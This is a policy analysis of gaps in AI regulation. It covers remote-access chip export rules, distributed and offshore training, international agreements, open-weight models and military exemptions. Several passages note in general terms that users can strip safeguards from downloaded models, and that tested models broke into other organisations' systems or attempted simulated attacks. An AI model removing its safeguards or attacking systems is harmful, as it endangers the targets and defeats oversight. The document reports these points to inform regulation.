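On 19 November 2026 a new regulation, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closed much of this route. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If a centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs the licence. BIS decides applications case by case.

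Centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days or face future export restrictions. This may surprise some of them, because BIS (2026) issued guidance in May that genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop ongoing activity if they otherwise followed the rules. In the new rule, BIS also makes claims about the legality of past arrangements that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls "significant but contestable".

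Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

The data-centre rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them:

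12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

At 40 percent of their peak speed, 760 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10²² operations a day. They would take just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶. A Chinese laboratory could hardly train a very large model in one unlicensed centre of this size, but it could train a biological model as large as Evo 2 in about twelve weeks.

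### What the rule leaves out

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Export rules do not cover chips that stay in the country, so a Chinese laboratory can use a cluster in Texas that would need a licence if it were built in Malaysia. American officials could at least subpoena the data centre in Texas.

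The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a social-media user sees next. These systems can run on the same chips as a language model, so someone has to check that a customer uses the chips only for recommendations. The rule also does not restrict most remote use of software. BIS has long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export, provided they can't download it. The rule deletes the export category for AI model weights, which came from a Biden-era regulation that the government never enforced.

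The rule's most important gap for AI safety is that it depends on who the customer is. A Swiss company could rent 100,000 chips in Norway and train a model that helps people make weapons, and the rule would not require anyone to test it. BIS cites weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks as reasons for the rule, but addresses them only by keeping computing away from particular countries.

Smuggling is a separate problem, because the law already forbids it. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. They acknowledge that some of this gap is innocent, since China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them. Prices are stronger evidence, because servers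 passing through Malaysia and Indonesia cost about $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary machines. The 1.5-gigawatt estimate also relies on private data, so outsiders can't easily check it.

The rule has already had some effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks had paused loans for related projects. Chip suppliers and banks need American goodwill, so the rule may work better through them than through direct action against a laboratory in China.

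### Training spread across several countries

Developers normally train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately and share their results only occasionally. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect used such a method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers in several countries. By the usual formula, the training took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. INTELLECT-1 is far from a frontier model, but it shows that the method works.

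Suppose three countries each required a licence only for training runs that used more than 10²⁵ operations within their borders. A developer could perform 9 × 10²⁴ operations in each country without a licence and end up with a model trained on 2.7 × 10²⁵. The EU Act and the American state laws avoid this problem because they count all the compute used to train a model, wherever the training happened. Enforcing them depends on finding the developer and getting an honest figure from it.

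The November rule partly deals with the problem by adding up the computing in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two centres with one owner and a fast connection would probably qualify. It is less clear whether the rule covers ten centres with ten owners that a laboratory connects with its own software, because the licence duty depends on knowledge and each owner might know nothing about the other nine.

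### Data centres in orbit and at sea

In late 2023, around the time of President Biden's executive order on AI, an art project called Del Complex advertised barges that would carry more than 10,000 H100 chips into international waters, beyond the reach of regulators. The idea that such a place would be lawless has persisted, and the technology is now partly real. In November 2025 the American startup Starcloud put a satellite carrying an H100 into orbit.

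No country has sovereignty over orbit, but under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction over it. States must also authorise and continually supervise their companies' activities in space. The United States can therefore regulate an American satellite that trains an AI model, just as it can regulate a data centre in Ohio. However, no federal law requires safety tests for such a model in either place.

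A company could look for a country with looser rules in which to register an orbiting data centre, but only a state involved in the launch can register it. American export rules also do not treat a launch into space as an export, so a data centre launched from Florida for Chinese customers might fall into the same gap as one in Texas.

Which country can regulate a data centre at sea depends on its distance from land. A coastal state has full authority up to 12 nautical miles out, subject to foreign ships' right of passage. Up to 200 nautical miles out, it has jurisdiction over platforms built for economic purposes. On the high seas, a ship is normally under the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state, the country that registers it. Shipowners already register ships in places such as Panama and Liberia for lower costs and lighter rules, and the owner of a floating data centre could do the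 same. The flag state might have no AI law and little interest in passing one.

In 2000 a company called HavenCo began offering data storage beyond the reach of governments on Sealand, a wartime fort off the English coast whose occupants claim it is an independent country. The business failed within a few years. It needed internet connections, supplies and paying customers on land, all of which other governments could regulate. An offshore AI company would need the same things, along with many chips from suppliers that must obey export law. Its owners would also remain subject to their home country's laws, and California's SB 53 has no exemption for developers whose servers are at sea.

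### Agreements between governments

The table compares the main agreements and proposals for closing these gaps.

| Agreement or proposal | Who is bound | What anyone verifies | Who stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | States that ratify it | States report to one another; no inspections | China |
| Paris Call (9 November 2026) | Nobody legally; six countries and ten companies signed | Outside testing "where appropriate" | United States, China, Google and Meta |
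| UN Secretary-General's call (23 November 2026) | Nobody yet | Independent oversight, if states agree | Unknown until there is a text |
| International AI agency and chip treaty (proposed) | States that join | Regulation, training runs and data centres | States that refuse, at the cost of advanced chips |
| AI Act, Article 78(5) | Nobody has to share information | Nothing | Countries without a confidentiality arrangement |
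| Cross-border compensation fund (proposed) | States or companies that join | Claims, after the harm | Probably rival powers |

The Council of Europe convention is a treaty, but its duties are general and concern human rights, democracy and the rule of law more than dangerous capabilities. The United States signed it in 2024, but signing does not oblige it to carry out the treaty. Eleven states outside the Council helped negotiate it, and Schwab and colleagues note that none was African. Countries that did not help write the treaty have less reason to join it.

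Signatories of the Paris Call, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promise to share alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google and Meta, whose models also broke into other organisations' systems during tests, did not sign. The promises may still have some legal force. California's case against OpenAI rests partly on the company's public statements about safety, and a company that signed the Call but ignored it could face a similar claim.

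Two weeks later, António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The Secretary-General can't impose one. The Security Council can bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. A year is also very short for reaching an agreement. States signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, seven years after the General Assembly called for one.

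The most ambitious proposal is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests an International AI Agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Each member state would regulate its own developers, and the agency would check that the regulation met a common standard. A second agreement would let only states with certified regulation import the most advanced chips. Belfield would start with shared testing and a register of chips, then add random audits and inspections of data centres.

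The plan gives countries a strong incentive to join, which most international agreements on AI lack. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies worldwide, whereas the nuclear goods that governments control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A country that lost access to those few companies would struggle to replace them.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is less encouraging in other ways. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme because they mainly visited sites that Iraq had declared. The NPT also lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons. If the United States and China demanded a similar privilege for AI, an international AI agency would have little say over most frontier developers.

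Belfield assumed that progress would keep depending mainly on ever more compute, and conceded that better algorithms or distributed training would make the plan much less attractive. Algorithms and distributed training have both advanced since then. Most of the 2026 Claude models fell below 10²⁶ operations, the level Belfield describes as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. Control over chips would still slow down a country that wanted to train and run many large models, but it would not reliably prevent one dangerous model.

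Sharing information is less ambitious and more likely to happen soon. Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, while officials in California thought state law did not require a report. Under such an agreement, the Commission could have told California what it knew, if a state agency counts as a foreign regulator. But the article permits sharing without requiring it, and the Commission can share only what companies have told it or what it has found out itself.

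Other proposals deal with what happens after the harm. The Lyon hospital would have to work out whom to sue, choose a court, prove fault and then collect the money abroad. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) looks at how other fields avoid some of these steps. Under the nuclear liability treaties, the operator of a plant is liable without proof of fault and must carry insurance, and governments may pay part of the remaining cost. Vaccine compensation programmes pay injured people from a fund, so they don't have to sue the manufacturer.

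Tran proposes no particular institution because rivalry between states makes agreement unlikely. Tran also questions whether taxpayers should cover private companies' risks. Nuclear power and vaccines have clear public benefits that can justify public money, and such benefits are harder to show for many AI products. Developers could pay into the fund instead, contributing more for riskier models so that careful companies pay less. But the fund would need a way to make foreign developers contribute, and a company that refused to pay would be as hard to pursue as Clearview.

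## Downloadable models

A regulator can threaten to bar a foreign company's chatbot from its market. That threat is much less effective once the company publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then copy the model and run it without the company's help.

### Who is responsible after publication

A hosted chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on computers its developer controls. The developer can refuse a request, close a user's account, correct a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model, and a regulator can order it to do any of these. If someone runs a downloaded copy on their own computers, the developer doesn't see the requests, has no account to close and can't take the copy back.

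Users can also train the model further, remove its safeguards and publish the result under a new name. Suppose a gang uses an altered copy to break into a hospital's computers. The police can arrest the gang's members if they find them. But the original developer published a model that refused such requests, the person who altered it may be anonymous, and the website that stored the file had no part in making it. None of these three would know about the attack in time to stop it.

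Several ordinary duties make little sense for downloadable models. The European Commission can require a developer to recall a general-purpose model from the market, but a recall can only stop new downloads from websites that cooperate. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, yet they may never hear about an incident involving someone else's copy. They must also protect the model against theft, which is pointless once anyone can download it.

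### The EU's lighter duties for open-source models

Under the AI Act, uploading a general-purpose model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market, even if the download is free. The provider is the developer who uploads the model, not the company that runs the repository, according to guidelines from the European Commission (2025).

Providers of free and open-source models have fewer duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

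| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the developer is foreign | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | Yes |

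Lawmakers included the exemption because they thought that open models helped research and the economy, and that publishing a model's weights and design already provided much of the transparency the documents were meant to give.

A downloadable model counts as open-source under the EU AI Act only if its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and the developer doesn't charge for it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that a licence doesn't qualify if it limits use to research or requires payment above a certain number of users. The licence may include proportionate safety restrictions. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 under a licence that *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls restrictive, so the model may not count as open-source in the EU.

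An open-source licence makes little difference for the most capable models, because models that pose systemic risk lose the exemption. The rule is sensible in principle, since publishing a dangerous model's weights does not make it safer. But the Commission must then try to enforce the heaviest duties against developers who may have no office or paying customers in Europe.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

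Thousands of people alter downloadable models, and most make harmless changes, such as teaching a model legal vocabulary. The Commission considers someone who modifies a model to be the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its guidelines treat using more than a third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change.

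Take the model with 400 billion parameters from the earlier calculation, which took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A third of that is 1.2 × 10²⁵. By the usual formula, a company would reach this figure by training the model on another 5 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁵

A more typical project might use 10 billion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10²² operations. That is one five-hundredth of the amount needed to make the company a provider.

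If the modifier doesn't know how much compute the developer used and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold for models with systemic risk at a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In the example, the company would then become a provider after training on about 1.4 trillion tokens. So a modifier who lacks this figure may face a stricter limit than one who has it.

A company that modifies a systemic-risk model beyond the limit must notify the European Commission and take on the duties for such models, but it has to document only its own changes. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and according to the guidelines, few modifications may currently qualify.

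The one-third rule is a reasonable way to spare small companies, but it doesn't detect danger well. As the research on fine-tuning showed, less than a tenth of the original compute can greatly improve a model at a narrow task, and removing safeguards takes far less than a third. The guidelines aren't binding, and their broader test mentions changes in systemic risk, so the Commission could still argue that a small but dangerous modification makes the modifier a new provider, although this would contradict its own published threshold.

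The Act partly makes up for this by putting the burden on the original developer. One of its recitals lists "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk. A developer who intends to publish weights should therefore assess what the model could do without its safeguards, as well as how it behaves at release.

California's SB 53 adds the compute for "the original training run" to the compute for later changes, and it has no one-third rule. On a literal reading, a small company that lightly altered a downloaded model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations might become a frontier developer itself. The Legislature probably didn't intend this, but the text doesn't clearly rule it out.

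### How far downloadable models trail closed ones

As of early December 2026, the best downloadable model is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares it with closed models on an index that combines many tests. For each downloadable model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

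Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because 29 more days passed without a better downloadable model. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American downloadable model, was 177 days behind. The gap was similarly small in 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap longer.

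Downloadable models appear to lag further behind closed models in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI puts the average general lag since January 2026 at four months, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag for cyber ability. Both lags give regulators some warning. If a closed model shows a dangerous new ability today, people will probably be able to download a model with a similar ability within a year, unless developers take steps to prevent it.

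### What Moonshot removed before release

Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training because it didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models could do, Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot then ran its own test of how well models could exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
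|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival downloadable model | 85.7% |

The filtering made the released model fail twice as many tasks as the unfiltered version. By Moonshot's count, it also achieved its stated aim, because people could already download a better hacking model from DeepSeek. But the released model solved well over twice as many tasks as its predecessor. A model that is good at writing and understanding software will also be fairly good at finding ways to break it, and Moonshot wanted to keep the general programming skill. On one coding test, the model came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

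Filtering may work better where dangerous knowledge overlaps less with useful knowledge. The developers of Evo 2, for example, could leave the genomes of human viruses out of its training data and still have a useful model of DNA.

Measures of this kind matter more for a downloadable model than for a hosted one, because the developer can't add safeguards to copies people already have. They are also better than built-in refusals, which a later user can remove. But a regulator would most want to know how much of the missing ability a skilled user could restore, and Moonshot's scores measure only the model as released.

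### The American dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, came out on 16 July 2026 and caused alarm in Washington. Within days, the press reported that the Trump administration was again considering ways to limit American use of Chinese models. The options included limits on government purchases and official security warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department had also considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to use their technology.

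The administration had no unified position. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, and threatened sanctions over distillation, which he called theft. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models at the time. David Sacks, by contrast, defended open weights and warned that new rules could entrench the largest companies.

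On 24 July 2026 Nvidia published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. The letter argues that downloadable models increase competition, let customers control their own data, and let many more people find and fix faults. It also argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. It concedes that developers can't control weights once they are published and that altered versions are hard to trace.

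Anthropic, which has never released a downloadable model, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later that the company had never asked for a ban. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubted that wide access always favours defenders, since an attacker might make a virus quickly while a vaccine programme takes years.

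Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, replied that Anthropic's other demands would remove much of what makes open-weight models good. He considers distillation a form of learning and thinks restrictions would lead the world's programmers to build on Chinese models instead of American ones. OpenAI and Google did not sign the letter at first, but did so within days.

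Almost everyone in this dispute had money at stake. Closed laboratories benefit if rivals face more rules, while Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips. Amodei's point about attackers is still correct, whatever his company's interests. A ban on business use would protect American companies from cheap competition and do very little about misuse. His proposal for equal tests would stop more downloadable models than hosted ones, because testers can give a hosted model credit for its filters and monitoring but should assume that somebody will strip the safeguards from a downloadable one. That is fair if downloadable models are more dangerous, but supporters of the proposal should openly acknowledge the unequal effect.

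No ban followed. As of October, the government had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In November, officials were considering a milder plan that would require companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). This plan has the same weakness as a ban, because hackers would ignore it.

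The White House left American downloadable models out of its voluntary testing programme. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), relaying American press reports, says that the August framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, though officials might add open ones after a breakthrough. This exempts the wrong models, because a tester who finds a problem in a closed model after release can still ask the company to fix it.

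### Testing before the weights come out

Kimi K3 shows that such a test is practical. Moonshot offered the model as a hosted service first and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American government testers examined it in the interval. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July.

The testers found that K3 was well behind the best closed models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The results probably didn't justify blocking the release, but the testers had no power to block it.

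Moonshot waited 12 days between launching K3.1 Pro and publishing its weights, so the commercial cost of a short wait seems modest. A law could require a similar interval for every highly capable model and let an authority delay publication. A developer abroad who ignores the rule is a harder problem, because once weights are published in one country, people anywhere can download them. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. Beijing has shown some sign of sharing the concern. In October it proposed export controls on AI technology for generating malicious software, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, which cites Reuters. An important question is whether publishing a model's weights would count as an export under those rules.

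### Duties on hosting platforms

Most people get downloadable models from a few large websites, of which Hugging Face is the best known. The companies that run these sites are easier to find than someone who modifies a model anonymously, and they have staff and customers that a regulator can reach.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting company can become liable for illegal content that it knows about and doesn't promptly remove. A model that breaks the AI Act might count as illegal content, but no court has settled this. The Digital Services Act also forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor what users upload, so a platform can wait until somebody complains.

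A narrow duty on platforms would be better than general monitoring. Platforms could ask for a test report before hosting a model above a certain level of ability, keep a record of who uploaded it, and remove altered copies when an authority orders it. Checking all the millions of models on these sites would be impossible for a small platform and useless in most cases.

Removing a model would slow its spread but not end it. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its first LLaMA model on request, and within about two weeks someone had put the weights on a file-sharing network with no central host. For now, the size of the largest models offers some protection. Even at half a byte per parameter, a model with 3 trillion parameters takes up 1.5 terabytes, so few people can run one at home. Most users would have to rent computers from a company that could, in principle, refuse them.

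### Protection at the point of harm

Some defences, such as screening DNA orders, work regardless of which model an attacker uses. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that institutions have to become more resilient because powerful tools will be widely available.

Better defense is the only remedy that helps against models people have already downloaded, but defenders have to move quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, a downloadable Chinese model. The model took security fixes that the Firefox browser's makers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases. Software makers can shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, but a hospital with old equipment can't respond as easily.

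### What restrictions would cost

Restrictions would also deprive people of beneficial uses of these models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and a program that diagnoses cassava disease offline on a farmer's phone. Hospitals and law firms can run a downloaded model without sending confidential records to another company. In September the best downloadable model cost 60 percent as much as the leading closed one and scored only three points lower, so competition from open models saves customers money.

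The benefit of downloadable models most relevant to regulation is that outsiders can examine them independently. Researchers can study a downloaded model for years without the developer's permission, but they need a company's cooperation to examine its internal models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

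That scrutiny has limits, because outsiders can learn little from weights about how a developer made them. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Outsiders can measure how well Kimi K3.1 Pro hacks, but they can't inspect the training data to confirm what Moonshot removed.

These benefits come mostly from models well below the frontier, and a rule limited to the most capable releases would exempt nearly all of them. A short compulsory test before publication is justified for the most capable models, since no later order can undo a release. Hosting duties and better defences are still necessary for models that are released without the test or turn out to be more dangerous than it showed.

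## Military and national-security exemptions

Lawmakers have deliberately exempted some of the most serious uses of AI from their laws. The EU AI Act imposes no duties on an army for using a model to choose targets, or on an intelligence agency for using one to search millions of private messages. Other laws still apply to both, but most predate AI, and outsiders can rarely check whether armies and agencies comply.

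### The exclusions in Europe and California

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private contractor. A separate clause keeps the Act from affecting member states' powers over national security.

Lawmakers explained the EU AI Act's exemption for military and national-security AI in Recital 24. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and lawmakers considered public international law a more appropriate framework for military AI.

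The Council of Europe's AI convention has three exemptions: one for most research and development before a system is available for use, one for national defence, and one for national security. The European Commission (2025) explained in a proposal to EU governments that matters of national defence fall outside the convention because the Council's statute excludes them. Countries also don't have to apply the convention to national-security activities, on the understanding that they respect human rights law and democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption, which is mostly fair because countries already had to follow human rights law.

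California's SB 53 has no general military exemption, but it gives way where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

### One model with public and military customers

Suppose a French company trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. It sells the model to the public as a chatbot and also supplies it to the French army and an intelligence agency.

| Use | Does the AI Act cover it? |
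|---|---|
| Members of the public use the chatbot | Yes |
| The army uses the same chatbot to plan strikes | No |
| A contractor builds a targeting system on the model, only for the army | No |
| The police borrow the intelligence agency's face-recognition system, built on the model | Yes |
| The company trains a separate model only for the army | Unclear |

The company must still document the public model, assess its systemic risk, protect its weights and report serious incidents, even if an army also uses the model. But these duties may reveal little about the military use. The army's version might refuse fewer requests, and the company might be unable to see what soldiers ask it. The company would then learn of an incident only if the army chose to report it.

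The last row is unclear because Article 2(3) excludes AI "systems" and doesn't mention general-purpose models. On a literal reading, a company that sold the army its own model would still have to assess systemic risk and answer to the AI Office. France would argue that this interferes with its powers over national security. A court would probably agree, because lawmakers are unlikely to have meant to exempt a targeting system but let the AI Office inspect the model inside it.

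If a military or intelligence system is used for police work, even temporarily, it comes under the EU AI Act. Recital 24 makes the body using it for the new purpose responsible for compliance, so police who took over a military face-recognition system would have to make sure it complied. The Act's ban on live face recognition in public places, which has narrow exceptions for the police, would apply immediately. The duties for high-risk systems would apply once the delayed rules take effect.

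It can be hard to tell when the use of an AI system has switched from national security to public security. France's domestic intelligence service also has police powers, and the same officers might scan a crowd for a foreign agent and for a wanted robber. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, points to this difficulty and argues that the exception contravenes earlier EU case law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applied when governments made telecoms companies keep or hand over customers' data, even for national security. A future ruling could therefore narrow the exception, most plausibly for private contractors.

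### Law that still applies

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to every weapon. Commanders must distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They keep these duties when they rely on a machine. But to convict a commander of a war crime, a prosecutor usually has to prove intent or something close to it, which is difficult if the commander honestly trusted a model that misclassified a wedding as a military convoy.

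Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires states to determine, before they use a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit it in some or all circumstances. This review is the law of war's closest equivalent to pre-release testing, but each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result. The United States never ratified the protocol, though it reviews weapons under its own policy.

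AI makes these reviews harder. An army that retrains a model may need to repeat the review, because the new version can behave differently. It is also unclear whether Article 36 covers software that only recommends targets. If a program ranks houses by the chance that a fighter is inside and an officer orders the strike, the army could argue that the missile is the weapon and the program is office software. That would be a poor reading of the article, which also covers new "means or method[s] of warfare", but no outside body can correct it.

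The Pentagon has an internal rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this in cases of urgent military need. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without congressional approval.

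Constitutional rights limit domestic surveillance. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and in 2018 the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past phone locations from a phone company. But American agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant. An AI model could write a profile of everyone in such a database, far more people than a human analyst could study. The European Convention on Human Rights has no blanket exemption for national security. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy because the safeguards were too weak.

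### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. At the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, more than 100 states wanted new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year.

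The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate legal rules on AI weapons. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and, at the end, refused to accept the word "negotiate". The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal status open. Their talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

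The majority could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons elsewhere, as supporters of bans on landmines and cluster bombs did. Each of those efforts produced a treaty within about two years, in 1997 and 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. An autonomous weapons treaty without those three would leave out some of the armies most able to build such weapons, though it might still make them harder to sell and more embarrassing to use.

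The Geneva result also weakens one of the EU's reasons for excluding military AI. Lawmakers left it to international law, which still has no rules written for it.

### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

In the United States, a supplier's contract briefly set some of the limits that legislation had not. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

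According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits and couldn't see the Pentagon's requests to the model. It wanted the limit on autonomous warfare because it thought Claude was not reliable enough for a use where a mistake could be grave. It wanted the one on surveillance because it believed that AI makes things possible "that existing law was not written to address".

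In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable.

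On 27 February, after Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and the company challenged the designations in two courts.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The statute before her concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a military system, and she held that Anthropic didn't fit that description. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. Her evidence included an email about the contract that a senior Pentagon official sent Anthropic the day after the designation, saying "we are very close here". She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another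 supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case on 25 September. It applied a 2018 law with a broader definition, under which the risk can come from "any person" who might "manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority held that the definition does not require a bad motive because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

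Both courts considered whether Anthropic could interfere with a military operation. Lin found it undisputed that the company can't change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The appeals court replied that Anthropic shapes every new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use old versions indefinitely. Both points are correct, but the second applies to any company that trains models, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind.

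Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 law was meant for deception and sabotage, not for a contractor that openly enforces its terms. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar criticism. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, so its view is not neutral, but its worry follows from the ruling, because another supplier that insists on a limit the Pentagon dislikes now risks the same label.

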